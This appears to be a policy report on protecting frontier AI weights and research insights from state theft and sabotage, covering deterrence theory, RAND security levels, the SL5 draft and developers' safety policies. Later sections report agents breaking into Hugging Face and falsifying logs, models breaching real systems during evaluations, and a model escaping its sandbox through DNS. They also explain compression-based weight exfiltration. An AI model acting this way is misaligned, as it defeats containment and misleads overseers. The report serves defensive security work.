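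Stronger security would give both camps more time, though they disagree about how to use it. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment to make its systems safe, whereas a lead of a few weeks would force it to rush. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that strong export controls and very strong protection for weights might make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term. The US government could then control the most advanced development through its own laws.

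### Sabotage

A state that can't catch up can try to slow the leader down. The publicly documented state intrusions into AI companies were meant to collect information, so the discussion of sabotage below is largely inferred from how training works.

Cutting the power to a data centre would achieve little, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and would lose only the work since the last copy. Destroying the chips would do far more damage, since a wrecked data centre could take a year or longer to replace, although a company with several could move the training run elsewhere. Quietly corrupting some of the data or calculations might be the most effective form of sabotage. If the developer notices two months later, its engineers have to work out which saved copies they can still trust, and they may have to start again.

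The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers and journalists attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2010 it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Analysts' estimates of the resulting delay to Iran's nuclear programme range from almost none to two years.

A state that already has access to a developer's network may lose it by committing sabotage, because the developer will search for the intruder once it discovers the damage. The state would then no longer be able to steal each new model. A state that can steal what it wants therefore has reason to leave the training run alone. It has more reason to attack if it lacks the chips to use what it steals, or fears that it will soon be unable to catch up with the leader. When AI doubles the speed of research, the leader loses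 two months of ordinary work for each month of disruption.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on that fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project to build superintelligence rather than let it succeed, and they think this threat should deter every state from a bid for dominance.

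Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. They think MAIM already describes how states would behave. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to state how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and let each other see some of what their projects are doing.

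Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike a rival that has so far attacked nobody. The victim might see the strike as the start of a war, and it could rebuild, so the attacker would have to keep striking.

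Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence also requires a state to know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. The state can count chips and photograph data centres, but satellite images may not reveal an advance in technique. It may therefore act too late, or attack over an advance that never happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the theory that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

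MAIM also conflicts with efforts to secure AI companies. A rival that can't penetrate a project can't monitor or quietly disrupt it, and must choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. But a rival that can sabotage a network can probably also steal from it. Governments that accept the theory would need another way to show each other what they are doing, such as inspections.

### Deterring theft

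The national deterrence strategy that experts ranked first in the survey by Gekker and colleagues is meant to protect AI developers from theft and sabotage. Its aim is almost the opposite of that of MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to hold developers back.

The ranking was by importance. When the experts considered cost-effectiveness, they put an online hub of security tools and guidance first. Gekker and colleagues want the strategy to signal a credible commitment to defending AI assets.

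Companies can make theft harder, but they can do little to punish a state that tries anyway. American law forbids them to hack back, and they can't impose sanctions or use diplomacy. If a foreign intelligence service faces no consequences for a failed attempt, it can keep trying until one succeeds. Only a government can impose those consequences, which is a good reason to make deterrence a high priority.

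Deterring theft is difficult. A penalty deters a thief only if its size, multiplied by the chance that it will be imposed, exceeds what the thief expects to gain. If a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a state, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the victim will detect the theft and its government will name the culprit and act, the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 billion. Better detection lowers that figure, so security and deterrence support each other. Theft of algorithmic insights is the hardest to deter, because the victim may never know that it happened.

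The United States also spies on other countries, so it can hardly declare all espionage unacceptable. In September 2015, after Barack Obama had been preparing sanctions, he and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw Chinese hacking of American firms decline around that time, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The episode suggests that threatening sanctions can have some effect for a while. But the agreement covered only theft for commercial gain, and a state that stole a frontier model could say it wanted the model for its armed forces.

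### The incident channel

Washington and Beijing have made more progress on accidents than on theft. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first took place in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited the White House, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

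A recent accident shows why the United States and China might need a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital, Beijing could easily have mistaken it for an American attack. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation while investigators worked out what had happened. The warning would need technical evidence to be convincing, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

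Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

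*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

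Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. But according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control and did not mention specific limits on military systems. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

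Neither government has said the channel will cover theft or deliberate sabotage, and a state is unlikely to use it to confess to either. The talks could still make sabotage less tempting if they reduce each side's fear that the other is about to gain a large lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could help build confidence, but that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

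## What it takes to keep a state out

Diplomacy has so far offered little protection against theft, so a developer that fears a foreign state has to rely mainly on its own defences. How strong they need to be depends on the attacker. A company that can stop a criminal gang may be unable to stop an intelligence service, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the type of attacker.

### Five attackers and five levels

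In 2024 RAND proposed two scales. One ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and the other ranks defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attackers at the OC level of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five attacker levels in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time for one operation | Budget |
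|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million |
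| OC5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The scale rates operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer's risk therefore depends on how much a state wants its model as well as on the state's skill.

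RAND puts insiders in OC3 with the criminal groups because defending against either takes similar effort. An angry engineer has little money but already has access. A spy working in the company for a foreign intelligence service has both access and the service's resources, so belongs higher on the scale.

The definition of the highest security level, SL5, is more cautious than that of SL4. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations. Under the definition that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, an SL5 system need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

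Even a good chance of stopping each operation may not be enough if a state keeps trying. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95 per cent of OC4 operations (an illustrative figure) and a state mounts ten in a year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary good practice. A company at this level updates its software, requires two-factor authentication, restricts access to sensitive files and gives new staff some security training. It gets much of SL1 by using modern devices and a large cloud provider.

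At SL2 the company applies the industry's best practice everywhere, because opportunistic attackers look for gaps. It encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy and logs every sensitive use. It also hires outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

At SL3 the company assumes the attacker already has some access, or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. Authorised staff work through an interface that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. Several people must approve sensitive operations. The company also searches its premises for hidden devices, sets traps for intruders, and gives an elite outside team its designs and code to help the team attack the company.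 Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so a mistake in one does not expose them.

At SL4 the company relies much more on hardware, because a state may know how to defeat software defenses. It isolates the machines that store the weights, puts special hardware at every connection to the outside and physically limits how fast data can leave. Guards keep phones and other devices away from the machines. Where suitable chips exist, the company uses confidential computing, in which a chip works on data inside a sealed area that even the server's administrator cannot read.

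Some of the measures at SL4 and SL5 defend against attacks that weaker opponents can't carry out. RAND lists 38 attack methods, and its experts thought eight of them were probably infeasible for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state.

### How RAND reached its judgements

The levels are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier developers and six government security specialists. The rest included security experts from other industries, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

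RAND usually required evidence that someone had used an attack method successfully before adding it to the catalogue. It also included some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1.

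These scores are RAND's rough estimate of the "center of mass" of expert opinion, not measured success rates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers. RAND did not test the scores by having anyone attack a company built to SL4. It presents the lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, and a company that implemented every measure could still be insecure.

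The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain for the attackers that matter most here. They also disagreed more about spying, physical break-ins and suppliers. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's radio emissions, power use or other physical traces, and over whether states have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about.

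RAND thinks it may have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and people who work in security have some interest in making the threat appear large. But it is consistent with known intrusions that victims took a year or more to discover. Some advanced tools are also cheaper than many specialists realise. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a device remotely.

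### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They lead a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, though contributors did not necessarily endorse the result.

The draft is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. (The SL5 Task Force gives three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.) It assumes an OC5 attacker. Its main case is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage. The draft therefore covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company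 as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to that danger.

The developer does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. An office in San Francisco can still reach a data centre elsewhere over an encrypted link, if both sites meet the standard. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, so a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

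Within this network, the machines that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves". They run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that the model designs run outside the enclave on a machine with limited privileges. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to the others, so staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives.

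That last rule could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, because the chips normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative workaround, which is to exchange updates by courier once a day.

A bigger consequence of the air gap is that a model inside the network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from research inside the company. A developer that also wants to sell such a model through an API would have to run another copy outside the SL5 network, and a state could attack that copy instead. SL5 as drafted therefore suits only models that a company is willing to keep from its customers.

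### Buildings and chips

The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside.

Computers give off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy may be able to read from a distance. The draft calls for shielding around the building and the racks that hold the weights. The racks must reduce signals to one ten-billionth of their power (a 100-decibel cut) across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying these signals, a more speculative reason for the same shielding.

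The chips have to protect a model even if an attacker controls the server around them. In the design Thiergart and colleagues describe, the weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the server's access to its memory before decrypting the weights, and encrypts anything sensitive again before the server can see it. It also encrypts its traffic with other chips, runs only signed programs and resists physical tampering. A secret key from the factory lets it prove that it is genuine.

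The chips on sale when the draft appeared did not do all this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial designs were generally not built to stop an attacker with physical access. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. In 2024 researchers proposed a remedy called Ascend-CC, an architecture in which the AI chip's security does not depend on the main processor, but this was a research design and far from large-scale use in data centres.

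### Why a developer has to start years early

A chip maker has to design security features into a chip before it sends the design to the factory, and developing them takes years. Shielded buildings and a pool of thoroughly vetted staff also take years. The first draft therefore concentrates on these slow items and leaves most of the ordinary controls to later versions. A developer can put SL5 in place in six months only if it has already done most of the work.

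Companies may build models that can automate AI research, the ones most worth stealing, before they have the defences to protect them. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

Besides the limits of private vetting, the draft leaves open how to screen incoming data for poisoned examples and hidden instructions. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods do not stop a sophisticated attacker and that a full solution needs a research breakthrough. They are also unsure whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links against a state, or whether suitable chips will be available in time.

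They also ask whether a company should certify its own buildings, as the draft allows. A security chief who certifies them may be under pressure from executives who want to start training. Outside inspection would make the certificate more credible, but the inspectors would learn a good deal about the defences.

### How fast the weights can leave

A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the hardware at the edge of an enclave lets out at most a million bits per second, copying out the whole file would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The limit holds even if the thief controls every computer inside the enclave and nobody has noticed. The SL5 draft requires such a limit but sets no figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model.

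A thief can compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing weights by well over sixteen times with little loss of ability, if the thief retrains the model afterwards. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 185 days to under 12.

That headline somewhat overstates the result. The baseline is 16 bits per weight, which matches the two bytes in the example. The main result used 1.15 bits per weight, a 13.9-fold reduction, so the theft would take about 13 days. The model tested was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

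A model with 7 billion parameters fared much worse. Compressing it about tenfold cut its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a test where guessing earns about 25. It received less retraining than the smaller model, which may explain part of the loss. Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression might work for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they measured only how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals, not how well it performed.

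These models are far smaller than a frontier model, and damage that barely shows on a multiple-choice test could ruin a long programming task. Still, a cautious defender should plan for 13 days, because a faster theft leaves fewer chances to notice it. If the defender has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 185 days has a 16 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 13 days has an 87 per cent chance.

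The developer can respond by lowering the limit, which would have to fall to about 36 kilobits a second for the compressed copy to take a year to send out. At four bytes per token, that is still more than 1,100 tokens a second, enough for the model to write about 20 answers at once at a brisk pace. A research team might manage with that if the model did its long reasoning inside the enclave and sent out only the conclusions, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

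Brown and colleagues assume that a public service has 100 million daily users and sends each of them ten pages of text, which comes to about 280 megabits a second. If all this traffic crossed a single boundary, a thief using 1 per cent of that capacity could remove a compressed copy of the model's weights in about five days. Also sending every user half an hour of video and some speech and images would multiply the traffic nearly 40,000-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send images and video to customers, so that the weights sit behind a much narrower connection.

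Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. One was to train the model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another was to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement, although recovering a whole model looked harder than recovering one layer.

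The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where the company made that copy. It cannot stop a theft, but if the stolen model turned up, it could help prove the theft and show which data centre had leaked. In the tests, the label remained fully readable after retraining on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because the same researchers used 1 billion tokens to restore their compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the label. Adding a watermark takes only a fraction of a second per layer, so it is still worth doing, but a developer should not count on it surviving.

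### Insights do not fit in a vault

A limit on outgoing data does not protect algorithmic insights. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could send out a two-page description of a training method in well under a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from the study of model weights and added six, most of which involve watching, listening or talking. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder, place a researcher under surveillance or draw out details in a friendly conversation. Another addition is former employees, who keep what they know when they leave. California generally does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor.

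To protect weights, developers start by moving them off laptops and into a few well-guarded places. Insights cannot be confined in this way because researchers need them in their code, documents and discussions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat compartmentalization as the main defence for insights, so that no one person knows everything.

One framework has five insight security levels. At the second, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company keeps a formal list of who may access each compartment of research, labels documents by sensitivity, and bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research. This is already somewhat inconvenient, but defence contractors work in much the same way.

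The fourth level is much stricter. Encryption separates the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot read files in another, and a planted spy should get only one compartment's secrets. The company may also circulate slightly different versions of a document to see which one leaks. It requires staff to take holidays, because a colleague covering for them may notice something odd.

At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers cannot work from home, face limits on travel and may even live on site. The company buys equipment for different compartments through separate channels, in case a state has compromised one supplier.

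AI tools can accidentally bypass these divisions. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may show a programmer a technique from a compartment the programmer is not allowed to access. The tool therefore has to be restricted to what its user can access, which makes it less helpful.

The evidence for this framework is thinner than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing. Only one was an AI researcher, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than the burden on research. The team converted the experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale.

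The experts agreed on compartmentalization, the danger from insiders and the basic measures at the first two levels, but disagreed about expensive physical protection. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a state. Each group may be generalizing from the attacks it has seen.

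The other dispute was about productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each company.

They note that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. This can make sense even if the insights are worth more in the long run, because the same effort protects a large file on a few servers much better than it protects ideas in hundreds of heads. But the company should then expect a determined state to learn many of its methods.

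### Whether it is worth trying

Sceptics argue that no system can withstand a top-priority state operation. RAND lists well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The Stuxnet malware reached the control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though they had no internet connection. A CIA programmer with a security clearance passed the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks.

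The objection is right that security can't be guaranteed, and the cautious definition of SL5 already reflects this. But it is a much weaker argument against spending money on security, because most state operations are not top priority. If a developer reaches SL4, a state that could have stolen its model with one of 100 ordinary operations has to use one of its few exceptional ones, and take people and secret tools away from another important target. A leading model could be worth more than $1 billion to a state, so the money alone may not deter it, but experts and unused software flaws are harder to replace.

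Natanz is also an imperfect comparison, because the attackers there had to get a small program, Stuxnet, into an isolated network, whereas someone stealing model weights has to get a very large file out.

Slowing a theft also helps. If a rival starts six months behind and needs four months to steal a model, it gets only two months' use of the stolen model before its own engineers would have caught up.

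Some defences delay a state less than they appear to. An intelligence service can spend years getting into a company before the model it wants exists, then steal the model as soon as training ends. Defences that only prolong this preparation raise the state's expenses without extending the developer's lead. A physical limit on the rate of outgoing data does delay the theft, because the state cannot start copying out the finished model until training ends. Such a limit is therefore one of the best investments against a patient state, provided the developer sets it low enough to slow the theft of a compressed model.

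SL3 is worth paying for at any frontier developer, since it also protects against criminals and ordinary dishonest employees. There is a good case for SL4 for any model that a state would want to steal. SL5 is harder to justify for a company that lives by selling access to its best model, because it would have to take that model off the internet. Such a company can still order the chips and prepare the buildings now, so that it can move to SL5 if it later builds a model too dangerous to let anyone steal.

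## What developers have promised and what the law requires

SL4 is the lowest of RAND's security levels that is designed to stop a state. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention it in their public safety policies as a recommendation, not a promise. To judge a policy or law on this subject, an outsider needs to know which attacker it covers, what triggers the duty and who checks compliance. Most are vague about the attacker, and those that name one usually don't cover a determined state.

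### Anthropic's standard since May 2025

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it thought its next models might cross a danger threshold. The most important threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 covers the security of the model weights as well as the filters on the public service, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen copy.

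The security standard in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers attackers including activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new attack methods or by recruiting insiders. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

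A footnote limits ASL-3's protection against employees to those who have no access to the systems that process the weights and cannot request it. Anyone with such access counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope, even if no foreign service is involved. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

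Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees are in a position to steal a model, and a capable state would gain little from the model's advice on weapons. This is sensible for weapons, but Anthropic's argument omits that a state might also want the model for hacking or to help its own developers catch up.

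The controls would still hinder a state attacker. Anthropic had described many of them in its plans for ASL-3. Access to the weights is temporary and requires approval from several people. Fake weights files serve as bait for intruders, and specialists sweep the offices for hidden devices. When the standard took effect, the company also said it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company met the standard. The policy called for independent experts to test the defences, but their findings went to management.

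### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was also committed to adopting at least the next standard, ASL-4, if a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. ASL-4 would protect the weights against "state-level adversaries", but Anthropic had not yet worked out what the standard would involve.

Anthropic (2026) replaced such promises with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Protection against states is now on the second list. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate AI research. The company's own plans for those models include research into extreme security, detailed logs of all critical development work, and published risk reports.

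The recommended level, SL4, may be too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by "top-tier states" much more dangerous. SL4 is meant to stop only a leading state's ordinary operations, but such a state might make stealing a model that automates AI research a top priority.

The remaining promises to delay a model depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it promises to hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make that case, it promises to match their protections before going ahead. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation that people worried about a race expect. Anthropic says it would strongly consider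 pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone leaves the least careful companies to set the pace. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than expected and that governments had been slow to act. Finally, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". That quotation only partly supports the change, because the old policy's minimum was a defence against states, which starts at SL4 on RAND's scale.

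The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He is largely right. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report in only two cases: when a model has crossed the threshold for automating research and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its models are secure. However, Anthropic changed its promise openly, before it was due, and has agreed to report where its security falls short of its own recommendations. That is more useful to outsiders than a promise the company no longer expected to keep.

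### The other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. This earlier protection is sensible because a thief can take the weights long before the public can use the model. But an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified what it would do about a Critical model.

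In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company improved the protection and encryption of the model's weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

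Google DeepMind was the clearest about which attackers its security should stop. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for a model that can automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind says the value of such security depends on other developers doing the same. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk, and to protect it from hackers as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor".

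| Policy | Attacker covered | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Most non-state attackers, untargeted state hacking, insiders without access to weights | Model may help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Management, with outside testers |
| Anthropic, recommendation for the industry | States, at roughly SL4 | Model can automate AI research or help experts develop novel weapons | Ideally a regulator or other third party |
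| OpenAI | Unauthorised access in general, including risks from staff | High capability before release, Critical during development | Internal advisory group and board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers matching SL2 to SL4 | Model reaches a listed capability | Internal councils |
| Meta | Hackers, not further specified | High or critical risk | Senior managers |
| xAI | Non-state attackers | None; applies generally | The company |

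### Scoring the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored all twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers, who worked for the non-profit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve considerably by copying one another.

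The scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether companies keep them. Protection against theft is only one part of the assessment, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is a weak indicator of how hard its models are to steal. The scoring also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

The findings on oversight are more relevant to security. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company's policy is worded this way, a security chief who finds a serious weakness just before a training run may have no authority to delay the run.

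### How secure the companies are

Public estimates of the security level that companies have reached are rare. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies' security staff, but she presented this as her own estimate, and the companies do not publish the information needed to check it.

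Even SL2 seems to have been incomplete in places. Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out.

The estimate is more than a year and a half old, and security has probably improved since. But companies have hired quickly, built more data centres and given AI agents access to their internal systems, all of which give attackers new ways in. If most leading developers are now at SL3, they can stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service that targets them.

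### Models that left their test environments

In 2026 it emerged that some companies could not reliably contain their own models. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

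On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, and gained limited internet access from an environment meant to have none. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The companies had placed the agents inside the network and let them run code, an advantage that a foreign hacker lacks. The incidents therefore don't show that a state could get in. They also don't show that weights could have been taken out by the same route, because a company may guard the servers that store its weights much better than a test environment.

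They do show that some barriers around AI workloads were weaker than the companies believed. A barrier that contains a model also limits what an intruder can send out, so an intruder with the same privileges as OpenAI's agents could probably have reached the internet too. Even a slow connection would have been enough to steal algorithmic insights, though not a large weights file.

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that needs a week to trace a conspicuous attack to its own computers could easily miss a spy who copies a few files a day.

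### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

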